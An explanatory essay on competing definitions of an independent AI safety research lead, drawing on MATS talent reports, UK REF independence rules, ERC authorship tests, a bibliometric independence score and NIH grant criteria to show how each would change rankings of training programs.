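# Who counts as an independent AI safety research lead: five definitions and how they change the ranking of training programs

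## What is an AI safety research lead, and why would anyone count them?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Most researchers work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and a few work alone on grants. They fall roughly into two roles, research leads and research contributors. Employers and colleagues expect leads to add value mainly by choosing and leading research projects, and contributors to do so mainly by carrying out projects that others have chosen. A lead is independent if they are free to define the research problem and choose how to approach it, whether they work alone or in a group. Other fields, such as medicine, have their own definitions of independence.

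AI safety training programs (fellowships, camps and courses) now have thousands of participants a year. Organizations and funders judge these programs partly by how many research leads they produce, but there is no agreed definition of a research lead. The possible definitions pick out different people. For example, someone can hold a grant but have no team, run a team that works on another person's ideas, or write the paper that a whole subfield builds on without ever supervising anyone.

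### Lead and contributor

The two terms come from career advice. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) sorts the jobs in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Rogers-Smith copied most of the scheme from Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of advice for alignment researchers, and credited it.

Each role comes in a theoretical and an empirical version. Theoretical leads propose questions that a person can answer mostly by thinking and writing. Empirical leads propose projects that achieve or explain something new with existing machine-learning systems, and empirical contributors join a team to carry them out. Theoretical contributors hardly existed in May 2022, when Rogers-Smith knew of openings at only one organization, the Alignment Research Center. Leads need strong "research taste", the ability to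 tell a promising direction from a poor one, but only moderate programming skill, while empirical contributors need strong programming skill but only moderate research taste.

Rogers-Smith admitted that nobody can fully separate the two activities. Leads still do some of the execution, and contributors still decide how to move a project forward. Job titles don't reliably distinguish them either. DeepMind had separate titles, Research Scientist and Research Engineer, while OpenAI and Anthropic used "Member of Technical Staff" for both. Even at DeepMind, people in either post could lead a project if they persuaded their manager and collaborators, though the company explicitly expected this only of Scientists. An engineer there who led an excellent project would, strictly, still be a contributor, because the definition depends on what an employer expects rather than what the person did.

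The wording has also changed. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career guide that Rogers-Smith helped with, describes a lead as someone who proposes projects, sets direction and manages a team. The team requirement is new. Rogers-Smith lists independent work among the settings for the role, so a theorist who works alone and picks good problems counts as a lead under that definition, but perhaps not under the 80,000 Hours one.

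Within the lead role, setting a research agenda is harder than choosing a good project. An agenda is a connected set of research questions with a stated reason why answering them would help. Rogers-Smith thought most people in the field would agree that anyone able to set good, novel agendas should do so. Rogers-Smith's examples of people who had were Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Chris Olah, known for work on what happens inside neural networks.

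Although the line is very blurry, Rogers-Smith drew it mainly because people with PhDs tended to fill the lead roles, so a reader deciding about graduate school needed to know which role to aim for. In April 2022, however, Rogers-Smith could name ten people without PhDs whose work fitted the lead category best and who seemed clearly worth funding. That was already a count of research leads, based on one person's judgment.

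### Kidd's memo of 2023

A year later, Ryan Kidd used the distinction in an argument about the field's strategy. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a short memo of points for discussion, he argued that the field should pursue more lines of research at once and that the main obstacle was a lack of good research leads. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, the largest of the training programs.

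The argument for pursuing more lines of research at once was roughly that powerful AI might arrive too soon for the existing teams to try one approach after another, and that pursuing agendas that would fail for different reasons makes it less likely that they all fail. A further reason was that existing organizations should stay small, because a group that outgrows its capacity to manage research loses its focus, so growth has to come from new groups.

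New groups need leads, and Kidd thought contributors were much easier to find. Engineering bootcamps can run at scale because they rely on machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, and need little from alignment researchers, who are scarce. Contributors also don't need to share the field's values as closely as leads do, so more people qualify. Engineers cost less than scientists, and leads attract outside money. Kidd called contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one, because adding a contributor may help a project finish sooner, while starting a second project alongside it requires another lead.

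The memo's other idea was that useful research depends on "owning" a threat model, which is an account of how AI could come to do serious harm, and a theory of change, which is an account of how a piece of research would help prevent it. Kidd did not define owning, but the reasons given make its meaning fairly clear. Alignment research gets little empirical feedback compared with ordinary science, so a researcher cannot wait for results to show that a direction was pointless. Much of the work that is ready to do could also help people build more dangerous systems, and somebody has to weigh that risk. When new kinds of AI system change the threat models, a researcher who owns both accounts can rework them and pick new problems, but one who borrowed them from a supervisor will be stuck.

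The memo offers weak evidence of a shortage. Kidd reported that few alignment organizations had formed despite massive interest, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after a long hiring freeze, hired five people as soon as one particular researcher joined. Both facts fit the thesis, but the second is a single case. Kidd's remaining example, that the safety nonprofit Redwood Research shrank partly because it could not train or hire more research managers, fits less well. A research manager supports and organizes other people's research and need not choose its direction, so a shortage of managers is different from a shortage of research leads.

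### Many juniors, few seniors

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 for MATS's *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. They described a field with plenty of talented newcomers and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops. Organizations therefore hire people who can set research agendas and work with almost no supervision from the start, and such people are scarce. The shortage sustains itself, because the people who could train more leads are mostly leads already.

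Interviewees also complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. If they are right, the last day of a fellowship is too early for a program to count its research leads. Teichman presents the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than measurements.

Kidd gave much the same account in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd said that safety teams had money and open positions, and that their "limiting constraint" was people who could quickly become research leads, managers or heads of new teams. One person on an Anthropic safety team, according to Kidd, had 18 direct reports.

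*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Weronika Żurek, 2026) is the fullest survey of the evidence. Żurek collected every post and document on the subject from about the previous three years. Żurek agrees that strong pipelines produce young researchers but that senior researchers who could mentor them are in short supply, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. The same figure appears in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), by Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. They projected participant numbers for 20 fellowships from public and private information, with actual data only through late 2024. Some of the fellowships are part-time, and someone who attends two in a year may well be counted twice. Even so, the figure is large compared with their estimate of the whole research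 workforce, which is a few thousand.

Żurek is much more careful about founders and leaders. Some organizations have reportedly looked for a leader for a long time, and Żurek's intuition is that leaders are scarce, but no systematic data confirm or refute this. Żurek also found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. Nobody seems to know how many organizations people start each year; Żurek guesses the low tens. A shortage of leaders could also be hard to see. For example, if a researcher takes over a vacant directorship out of duty, the position no longer counts as vacant.

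Żurek cautions that, apart from the part on grantmaking, the review leans heavily on material from Kidd and MATS. The memo, the interviews and much of the review therefore trace back to one organization, whose business is training researchers. Kairos and Constellation argue that the tightest shortage is of generalists who can run programs and organizations. They report that research postings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other postings often attract between zero and five. They published this while announcing a new program for generalists. These interests don't make either account wrong. The shortage of senior researchers seems real, since employers keep describing it, but its size is unknown, and the descriptions use "senior researcher", "manager", "founder" and "research lead" interchangeably.

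MATS acted on its own diagnosis in August 2026 by launching a Residency for researchers with ambitious agendas. Residents are paid a salary to pursue their own agenda for 6 to 24 months, whereas ordinary MATS fellows work under a mentor for 12 weeks.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS also sorts researchers into three types, which readers easily confuse with the lead and contributor roles. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) derives these types from interviews with 31 senior figures in the field. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and often open new lines of work. Examples include Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger. Iterators are empiricists who run fast, efficient cycles of experiments. Ethan Perez is the central example, and others include Olah, Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks. Amplifiers know enough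 to be useful researchers but excel at communication and at managing people and projects.

Whether someone is a lead depends on what they are responsible for, whereas the types in the MATS scheme describe what people are good at. yams and colleagues themselves regarded their scheme as meaningfully different from the lead and contributor one. Rogers-Smith's two model agenda-setters were Christiano and Olah, and in the MATS scheme one is a connector and the other an iterator. Not every connector is a lead, either. yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced connectors, who might not be equipped to refine their ideas or take on leadership. Some iterators eventually run teams and others never do. An amplifier may lead a large group while someone with stronger research taste decides what the group studies.

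Confusing the two would also distort any estimate of how many leads the field needs. In 2024 few organizations wanted to hire connectors, because most small labs exist to pursue the vision of the one connector who founded them. A commenter on the MATS report objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The objection also applies to research leads, at least those who would start something new, because a hiring survey cannot measure demand for founders of organizations that do not exist yet. Forecasts also differ. Most of the technical organizations in Teichman's interviews expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over day-to-day experimental work. Kidd, in the podcast interview, expected amplifiers to become more valuable instead.

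### The training programs

The main programs differ in length and in how much choice they give participants. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes the formats of several of them.

- MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) places fellows with mentors, the researchers who supervise their projects, for 12 full-time weeks in Berkeley or London, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months.
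- SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is a part-time, remote program in which participants join projects that mentors have proposed.
- AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program that forms teams around projects, each proposed by the person who will lead the team.
- PIBBSS, whose parent organization now uses the name Principles of Intelligence, runs a fellowship that brings researchers from the natural and social sciences into AI safety.
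- LASR Labs, in London, has small teams take a project from conception to publication in 13 weeks.
- ERA, in Cambridge, England, offers a 10-week fellowship in AI safety and governance.
- Pivotal runs a research fellowship that had produced 129 alumni over seven cohorts by its count for a recent application round.
- GovAI runs three-month fellowships in AI governance, and those on its research track work on a project of their choice.
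- Astra is a five-month fellowship at Constellation for people who are moving into full-time AI safety work or founding organizations.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company, supports outside researchers on safety projects.
- ARENA is a bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches engineering skills for alignment work.
- BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses.

Kairos and Constellation describe a usual route from BlueDot to ARENA, then SPAR, then MATS, then a junior research post. A research lead who took that route is an alumnus of four programs, and all four can claim the credit.

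### From a role to a rule

An operational definition says which observable facts put a person in a category, so that different people can count the same way. For example, US government statisticians count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. This excludes someone who wants a job but gave up looking last year. The unemployment figure is still useful because readers can find out what it covers.

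The descriptions of research leads don't include a rule for deciding who counts as one. Expectations, taste and ownership of a threat model can't be observed directly, so a rule has to use something observable instead. There are five plausible candidates. The first is being a principal investigator, a term from grant-making for the person named on a research grant as responsible for the project.

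| Criterion | Observable fact |
|---|---|
| Holding a grant as principal investigator | A funder names the person as responsible for a research project |
| Founding an organization or heading a team | The person is a founder, or holds the post of team head |
| Supervising junior researchers | A program or employer lists the person as a mentor or supervisor |
| Setting an agenda that others adopt | People outside the person's own team choose to work on the agenda |
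| Authoring agenda-defining work | The person is an author of a text that sets out a research agenda |

Each criterion will produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a person whom the criterion counts but who does not lead research, such as a founder who only handles their organization's operations. A false negative is a lead whom it misses, such as the hypothetical DeepMind engineer. The criteria also differ in how much they require, and that alone can change the count a lot. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what 56 of its scholars could achieve. The mentors judged that 77% (about 43) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% (about 23) could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% (about 9) could found a new research organization. The mentors were forecasting ability, so these figures don't measure how many scholars went on to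 do these things.

Programs publish such outcome figures to recruit applicants. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it said that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. Funders see these figures too. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, has donated to MATS and has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, on where to give. When he introduced Kidd to listeners, he cited the number of MATS alumni, 446 at the time, and named two who run research organizations. It is hard to know from outside how much such figures have influenced grants. A funder comparing two programs would at least want to see the share of alumni who meet the criterion alongside the count, since a program can have a higher count simply because it is larger.

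Applicants can use these numbers too, because applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on the MATS application alone, for a cohort with a rumored acceptance rate of 8%. According to MATS's website, 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That figure is useful to applicants who want a job in the field, but those who want to choose what they work on would also need to know how many of these alumni choose their own work.

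## What does it mean for a researcher to be independent?

A program that counts the alumni who choose their own work has to define what choosing means. US biomedical researchers faced a similar problem. In 2002, the median age at which PhD researchers won their first research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was 42. The NIH asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to help people become independent sooner, which led to the National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* (2005).

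*Bridges to Independence*, a 2005 National Research Council report on biomedical research, defines independence as freedom of thought, meaning the freedom to define the problem "and/or" to choose or develop the best way of attacking it. Someone with this freedom may work alone, lead a group, or belong to a consortium in which each member contributes different expertise. An independent researcher need not be solitary, self-sustaining or separately funded. This definition replaces the traditional one, which the report calls outdated. Biomedical researchers had counted as independent once they had a tenure-track post and a first R01, the NIH's standard grant for an investigator's own project.

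The "and/or" lets the definition include people who don't choose the problem. The committee thought that people in large groups can be independent even when others set the overall goals, provided they work out their own strategies for reaching them, as a good research contributor does. *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2019) quotes the definition with "and" instead, which excludes anyone who doesn't choose the problem. This stricter version suits research leads better, because the people whom Kidd and others call scarce are those who can pick good problems. Under the looser version, many experienced engineers at AI companies would qualify.

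The committee couldn't measure freedom of thought either. Most of its statistics concern researchers' ages and grants, because the NIH records those. Grants can be misleading, as the committee's own example of early success shows. Marshall Nirenberg had a laboratory at the NIH at 27, funded from the agency's internal budget. He deciphered the genetic code at 31 and won a Nobel Prize at 41. The committee remarked that in the climate of 2005, he might have received the prize before his first NIH grant.

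### Intellectual, financial and organizational independence

People use "independent" for at least three conditions. Intellectual independence is the freedom the National Research Council described. Financial independence means the researcher receives the funding directly, so a supervisor or employer can't end the work by withdrawing it. Organizational independence means having no boss who assigns or approves the work. In AI safety, "independent researcher" usually has the organizational sense of someone without an employer, but that person may still be working through someone else's list of open problems.

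| Person | Intellectual | Financial | Organizational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company who picks their own problems | Yes | No | No |
| Postdoc with their own fellowship in a mentor's laboratory | Often | Yes | No |
| Grantee working alone through another researcher's problem list | Only over the approach | Yes | Yes |
| New professor whose funders accept only safe continuations of earlier work | Partly | Yes | Yes |

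The two academic cases come from the committee's account of biomedicine. Most postdocs were paid from grants to the head of their laboratory, who could require them to spend all their time on the research described in that grant. The National Research Council therefore recommended moving money into awards in postdocs' names, including a new grant for postdocs to pursue their own projects in a mentor's laboratory. It hoped that financial independence would lead to intellectual independence.

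But the need for funding can also keep researchers from becoming independent. NIH reviewers wanted preliminary results before they would fund a project, and a new investigator's preliminary results usually came from somebody else's laboratory. It was therefore safer to continue that laboratory's research under one's own name. A new investigator could have a grant, a laboratory and a team, and still be working on the problem they were given as a postdoc.

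The five criteria for research leads track different kinds of independence. Holding a grant is mainly evidence of financial independence, and founding an organization is mainly evidence of organizational independence, while writing an agenda is evidence of intellectual independence. Supervising juniors is weak evidence of any of them, since postdocs often do it in other people's labs. Owning a threat model and a theory of change, as Kidd called it, is purely a matter of intellectual independence. Intellectual independence therefore matters most for identifying leads, but is the hardest to observe. An outsider can look up who received a grant or who runs an organization, but usually can't tell who thought of the project.

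### The UK's Research Excellence Framework

British universities have had to classify each researcher as intellectually independent or not for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research. REF results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year (REF 2029, 2026). In the 2021 round, universities had to submit all staff with significant responsibility for research. Staff on contracts for both teaching and research usually counted as independent by default, but those on research-only contracts counted only if their university judged them independent.

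Under REF 2021, an independent researcher was someone who "undertakes self-directed research, rather than carrying out another individual's research programme". This is very close to the line between research leads and research contributors. The funding bodies offered three indicators that applied in every discipline:

- leading an externally funded project, as principal investigator or equivalent
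- holding a fellowship, won in open competition, that requires independence
- leading a research group, or a substantial or specialised work package (a self-contained part of a larger project)

In the social sciences, arts and humanities, universities could also consider whether a person was a named co-investigator on a grant or had significant input into the research design. One indicator might not be enough to show independence, and being named on a publication was never enough by itself.

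In its *Key decisions*, the REF 2021 Steering Group expected most postdoctoral assistants on project grants to be ineligible, unless they had significant input into the design or led a work package. It also didn't expect the definition to cover research outside a person's contracted duties. The REF's test was therefore based on a person's job, as is Rogers-Smith's definition of a research lead. A postdoc who spent the week on a professor's project and wrote a field-changing paper at weekends would fail the REF's test. This would be a serious defect in a test for AI safety, where people often try out their own ideas before anyone pays them to.

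Each university wrote its own procedure for applying the definition. These differed a lot.

Lancaster University's *Staff Eligibility* required research-only employees to be at grade 7 or above to count as independent, because the university regarded grade 6 as a training grade. They also had to hold a competitive independent fellowship or be principal investigator on external projects typically worth at least £250,000 in total. Outside the sciences, a co-investigator's share of the same size also met this second requirement. Lancaster did not list the third national indicator, leading a group or a work package.

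Imperial College London relied more on judgment. It excluded research assistants, and faculty committees reviewed all other research-only staff case by case. They considered grants, fellowships and whether the person led a research group or a specialised work package. A central group settled unclear cases. Imperial still had a grant threshold, but it was £50,000, a fifth of Lancaster's. The grant could date from any point in the assessment period, whereas Lancaster required it to be running on the census date. Imperial told staff that the decision applied only to the REF and would not affect promotion or pay.

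The University of Cambridge's *Staff eligibility in REF2021* started from job titles. Principal research associates counted, apart from rare exceptions. Senior research associates normally counted too, except for some in six subject areas, including clinical medicine, physics and engineering, who mainly managed projects or prepared other people's proposals. Postdoctoral research associates counted only if they met the criteria, and could nominate themselves for consideration. Cambridge added several indicators, such as supervising PhD students and being the corresponding author of independent publications. It also reworded the definition to exclude people who "solely" did research under direction, so a postdoc who spent most of the week on a professor's project and the rest on their own project could count.

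Two hypothetical biologists, both research-only staff above the entry grades, could have been judged differently at different universities. The first is principal investigator on a £100,000 grant and has no other indicator of independence. Imperial's committee would have had a reason to count this person, but Lancaster's usual threshold would have excluded them. The second has no grant but supervises two PhD students and is corresponding author on several papers. Cambridge accepted both facts as evidence of independence, but Lancaster accepted neither. Imperial's committee would have asked whether the person also led a group or a specialised work package.

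All three places used the same national definition, so much of the disagreement came from their local rules rather than from assessors judging the same person differently. AI safety training programs could easily have the same problem, with each counting "independent researchers" under its own rule.

The University of Bath had to identify early-career researchers, so its faculty panels decided the date on which some staff had first met the criteria for independence. Training programs might do the same for their alumni. They could then report how long alumni took to become independent, and funders could fairly compare cohorts of different ages.

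The next exercise, REF 2029, keeps the definition of independence and has submissions due in November 2028. Universities will no longer submit individual staff, as the University of York's *The HESA return as the basis for the REF volume measure* explains. The size of a submission will instead depend on the average full-time equivalent of eligible contracts over two academic years, 2025–26 and 2026–27, so a grant that ends just before a census date will matter less. Universities must still decide which staff on research-only contracts are independent. REF 2029's *Code of Practice template* (2025) again lets each university set out its own criteria and evidence, so the local differences can continue.

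REF 2029 also has a national list of fellowships that universities can treat as signs of independence. Some of these, such as the Royal Society's University Research Fellowship, only support the transition to independence, so a person can count as independent before completing it. The list also includes the Starting Grants of the European Research Council (ERC), which has its own test of independence.

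### A paper without the supervisor

The ERC, which funds ambitious basic research for the European Union, offers Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million over five years, plus extra money in some cases. Under its 2027 rules, researchers can apply if they defended their PhD within the previous ten years (ERC, 2026). They should have shown evidence of "the potential for research independence". The ERC's example is at least one important publication as main author, or a publication without the participation of their PhD supervisor.

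Either is enough, and both are only examples. Panels also see a list of up to ten research outputs, and applicants may explain their role in each. For the next grant up, the Consolidator Grant, the ERC wants evidence of independence itself but gives no example.

The supervisor test is easy to apply because it requires only a list of authors. If the research goes on without the supervisor, the supervisor probably wasn't the source of all the ideas. But van den Besselaar and Sandström point out that the test is easy to game. A supervisor who knows the rule can stay off one paper. This helps the student a great deal and barely affects a senior academic, but it doesn't change who chose the problem. In applicants' CVs, van den Besselaar and Sandström found papers that left out the supervisor, some of which included a co-supervisor.

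The test can also fail someone who still enjoys working with a former supervisor and now supplies most of the ideas, because they may have no paper without that supervisor. The main-author alternative helps that person, but it also lets in almost everyone else, because PhD students are often main authors of papers on problems their supervisors gave them. Van den Besselaar and Sandström interviewed ERC panel members and found that independence was a major concern, but how to measure it remained unclear.

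The supervisor test gives some evidence that a researcher is independent before winning a Starting Grant. The grant itself is probably better evidence that they are independent afterwards, because the holder directs the project and can take the money to another institution. The ERC expects to award only about 370 of these grants in the 2027 round, and its panels judge the originality of the project as well as the applicant's record.

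### Measuring distance from a supervisor

Peter van den Besselaar and Ulf Sandström, who work on measuring research, wanted a measure of independence that was harder to game. They were also worried about prejudice, citing research in which reviewers often described women as dependent on their supervisors and men as independent, even when the men followed their supervisors' lines of research.

Their method compares a researcher's publications with those of the former PhD supervisor, including the supervisor's papers from the decade before the PhD began. It produces four numbers. Two come from a network containing only the researcher and the researcher's co-authors, in which a line joins any two people who have written together.

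The first number is the supervisor's eigenvector centrality, a measure of influence in a network. Each person's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of everyone they have written with, so links to well-connected people count for more. The researcher, who is linked to everyone in the network, scores 1. A supervisor who scores close to 1 is almost as central to that network as the researcher, so a lower score means the researcher is more independent.

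The second is the supervisor's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among the supervisor's contacts in the network who have also written with each other. A high coefficient means more independence. It is high when the supervisor belongs to one tight group, such as the old laboratory, because nearly all of the supervisor's contacts have written together. If the supervisor instead appears in all of the researcher's separate circles, many of those contacts have never written together and the coefficient is low.

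The third is the share of the researcher's papers that the supervisor did not co-author. This is another count of co-authorship, although Van den Besselaar and Sandström present it as a measure of whether the research itself is different. It effectively turns the ERC's test from a yes or no into a percentage.

The fourth is the share of the researcher's topics in which the supervisor has not been active. An algorithm finds the topics by grouping papers with similar references. The similarity of two papers is F/√(S₁S₂), where F is the number of references they share and S₁ and S₂ are the total number of references in each. Two papers with 25 references each, 10 of them shared, would score 0.4. A topic doesn't count as shared if the supervisor worked on it only marginally and long before the researcher took it up.

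They combine the four into one score:

Independence = [(1 − centrality) + clustering + share of own papers + 2 × share of own topics] ÷ 4

They doubled the topic share because it never exceeded 0.5 in their data. It can in principle reach 1, so the highest possible score is 1.25, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean "80% independent".

Suppose a researcher has written four papers, each with two new colleagues. In one case, the supervisor is an author of only the first paper, and the other three are on a topic the supervisor has never worked on. In another, the supervisor is an author of all four. In a third, the supervisor is an author of only the first paper, but all four are on topics the supervisor already publishes on.

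| | Moves on | Never leaves | Leaves only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's centrality | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Supervisor's clustering | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Share of own papers | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Share of own topics | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Independence score | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

The centrality of 0.55 comes from solving three equations. Let s be the score of the supervisor and of each of the two colleagues on the first paper, p the score of each of the other six colleagues, and λ the constant of proportionality. The supervisor is linked to the researcher, who scores 1, and to two people who score s, so λs = 1 + 2s. Each of the other six is linked to the researcher and to one colleague, so λp = 1 + p. The researcher is linked to all nine, so λ = 3s + 6p. The solution is λ ≈ 3.80 and s ≈ 0.55. The clustering figures come from counting pairs of contacts. A supervisor on all four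 papers has nine contacts, who form 36 pairs, and 12 of those pairs have written together.

In the third career, the score rises from 0.08 to 0.55 if the supervisor chooses not to be a coauthor on three papers. Three of the four numbers are therefore nearly as easy to game as the ERC's test. The topic share is harder to game, because the supervisor would have to stop publishing on the topic.

Van den Besselaar and Sandström tried the method on four scientists whom research managers had considered very promising early in their careers. A and B worked in one specialty, C and D in another. A and C became full professors, while B and D left for industry. All four reached the decisive point about nine years after the PhD.

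| Scientist | Centrality | Clustering | Own papers | Own topics | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Professor |
| A | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 | Professor |
| D | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | Industry |
| B | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Industry |

Publication and citation counts would have predicted the wrong outcomes. B published about as much as A and had far more citations, and D had more citations than C. The ERC's test would not have helped either, because all four would have passed, even B, who had two papers without the supervisor.

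A quarter of D's papers had neither of the two supervisors as an author, but all of those papers were on topics where a supervisor was active. Van den Besselaar and Sandström found that the supervisors had started publishing on those topics years before D did, which suggests that D was dependent on them rather than doing original work that joined their fields.

This is very little evidence. With two pairs, random guessing would pick both future professors one time in four. The pairs were chosen to be alike in field and talent but different in independence, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of cases. The paper calls itself a proof of concept and asks for tests on larger samples. Becoming a professor is also a narrow measure of success, because B and D may well have gone on to lead research in industry. It would be a poor standard for AI safety, where many leads work at companies.

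### What carries over to AI safety

The REF's central question, whether a person is pursuing their own research program or someone else's, applies best to AI safety because an evaluator can ask it about anyone, with or without a PhD. The thresholds fit the field poorly. For example, a six-month grant for one person would fall far short of Lancaster's £250,000, even if the grantee chose everything about the project.

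The bibliometric measures need a supervisor, and many people in AI safety never had one, but a program mentor could stand in. *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?* (2022), a later conference paper on calculating such indicators at large scale, makes a somewhat similar substitution. The main difficulty was finding out who had supervised whom, so the paper proposes treating a person's dominant co-author during the PhD as the supervisor. This would be easier for MATS or SPAR, since the programs know who mentored whom. An evaluator could calculate what share of an alumnus's papers, and of their topics, in the two or three years after the program did not involve the mentor.

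High shares would show that the person had moved on from the mentor's research. Teichman's interviewees complained that short fellowships reveal too little about independence, and this evidence would help with that.

A high share of papers without the mentor and a high share on new topics would not show that the person had chosen those topics. Suppose a fellow leaves a mentor for a job at an AI company and spends two years on a project that a manager there designed. Both shares could be 100%, but the fellow would still be a research contributor. PhD graduates can also move from one boss to another, but leaving a PhD supervisor after several years is stronger evidence of independence than leaving a mentor after 12 weeks. Van den Besselaar and Sandström suggest calculating their indicators for all of a researcher's frequent early co-authors. In AI safety, the calculation should also cover the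 current manager.

The mentor measure would also miss some leads. For example, a mentor may hire a former fellow, who gradually takes over directing their joint work while both names stay on the papers. The measure could misclassify former fellows of prolific mentors too. Van den Besselaar and Sandström note that when supervisors have many more papers than their students, dividing the work into narrow topics tends to produce more shared topics. A mentor who takes several fellows a year and co-authors all their papers could soon be "active" in much of a small field, which would make all the former fellows look dependent.

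A paper coauthored with a mentor is weaker evidence of dependence at GovAI, where research fellows choose their own projects, than at SPAR, where mentors propose them. Mentors probably also have different habits about authorship, which a ranking based on coauthorship with mentors would partly reflect.

Long author lists can make the network measures useless. Van den Besselaar and Sandström warn about fields, such as parts of physics, where everyone is on every paper. The network is then a single group and the clustering coefficient is 1 for everybody, so nobody's contribution stands out. Papers from large AI safety teams can have the same problem. A statement of who proposed the project and who ran the experiments would be more informative, and some papers already include one. The ERC similarly invites applicants to explain their role in each output, though they have an obvious incentive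 to overstate it.

Independence is even harder to measure from forum posts. Much AI safety research appears on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, not in the journal database that van den Besselaar and Sandström used. They mention an earlier study that tried the approach with Google Scholar data, including on a computer science case, so the method may not depend on that database. But many posts have a single author, which leaves no co-author network to analyze, and posts tend to have few formal references. An evaluator could use hyperlinks instead, but a handful of short posts would give unreliable topics, and the method already fails on small sets of papers. The ERC's test would be almost meaningless, because anyone can quickly publish a post without their mentor.

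Posts have exact dates, and they often come out well before any paper on the same idea. In a case like D's, an evaluator could check whether the fellow or the mentor wrote about a topic first. But whoever posted first may have gotten the idea from the other in a meeting.

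## Does holding a grant make someone a lead?

A grant application shows something that papers and forum posts often don't. Before the work starts, someone has written a research plan and taken responsibility for it, and a funder has decided whether to trust them with the money. Under a grant criterion, a person could count as a research lead once they have held a grant that meets four conditions:

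- The funder names the person as principal investigator, or as lead applicant if it doesn't use that term.
- The person won the grant in open competition.
- The grant is worth at least $50,000 and lasts at least six months.
- The project is the person's own design.

The minimum size and length are somewhat arbitrary. They are close to those of the smallest projects that two of the field's larger funders usually support, and the minimum size is far below Lancaster University's £250,000. An evaluator can often check the name, the competition and the size from public records. Judging who designed the project is harder because it usually requires the proposal, which few funders publish.

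The main argument for this rule is that someone outside the training program makes the judgment. A program has an interest in calling its alumni research leads, whereas a funder that backs the wrong person wastes its money. Grants can also be competitive. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI published the full list of awardees, so anyone can compare it with a program's list of alumni.

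But the grantmakers judging applicants may be less expert, and less independent of the training programs, than this argument assumes. Żurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, that they can't keep up with the field's needs, and that many are quite junior. Some also have ties to the training programs. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which fellows investigate grants and process incoming proposals for one of the field's main funders, mentored by someone who works there.

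Winning grants may also be a different skill from choosing research. Van den Besselaar and Sandström mention being a principal investigator as one proposed sign of independence, but they argue for treating grant success as a separate quality. In an earlier interview study they cite, panel members assessing job candidates also listed past grants and independence separately.

### The first R01 in biomedicine

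Biomedicine has long used a version of this rule. The NIH tracks the age at which investigators receive their first R01 or one of nine equivalent awards, as one of several indicators that they have become independent. *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (NIH, 2026) reports a median age of 42 in the 2025 fiscal year, and 41 for those with PhDs. The median varied a lot by award. It was 34 for the DP5, which is meant for early-career researchers, and 46 for the U01, a cooperative agreement.

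NIH counts only some grants when deciding whether an investigator is still "early stage", a status that brings special consideration in funding decisions. Investigators lose it after they have "competed successfully" as principal investigator for a "substantial NIH independent research award", according to NIH's *Early Stage Investigator (ESI) Policies*. Under NIH's *Can I Retain Early Stage Investigator Status* (2026), a researcher who takes over someone else's grant keeps the status because they didn't compete for the grant. Small grants (R03) and exploratory grants (R21) didn't count as substantial, according to NIH's archived *Investigator Policies FAQs*.

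NIH's new *Science-Driven Research Project Cooperative Agreement (UP1)* has made that line less clear. It covers both exploratory projects of up to three years and standard projects of four years or more, and either kind ends a person's early-stage status. Two researchers testing equally speculative ideas could therefore fall on different sides of the line if one has an R21 and the other a UP1.

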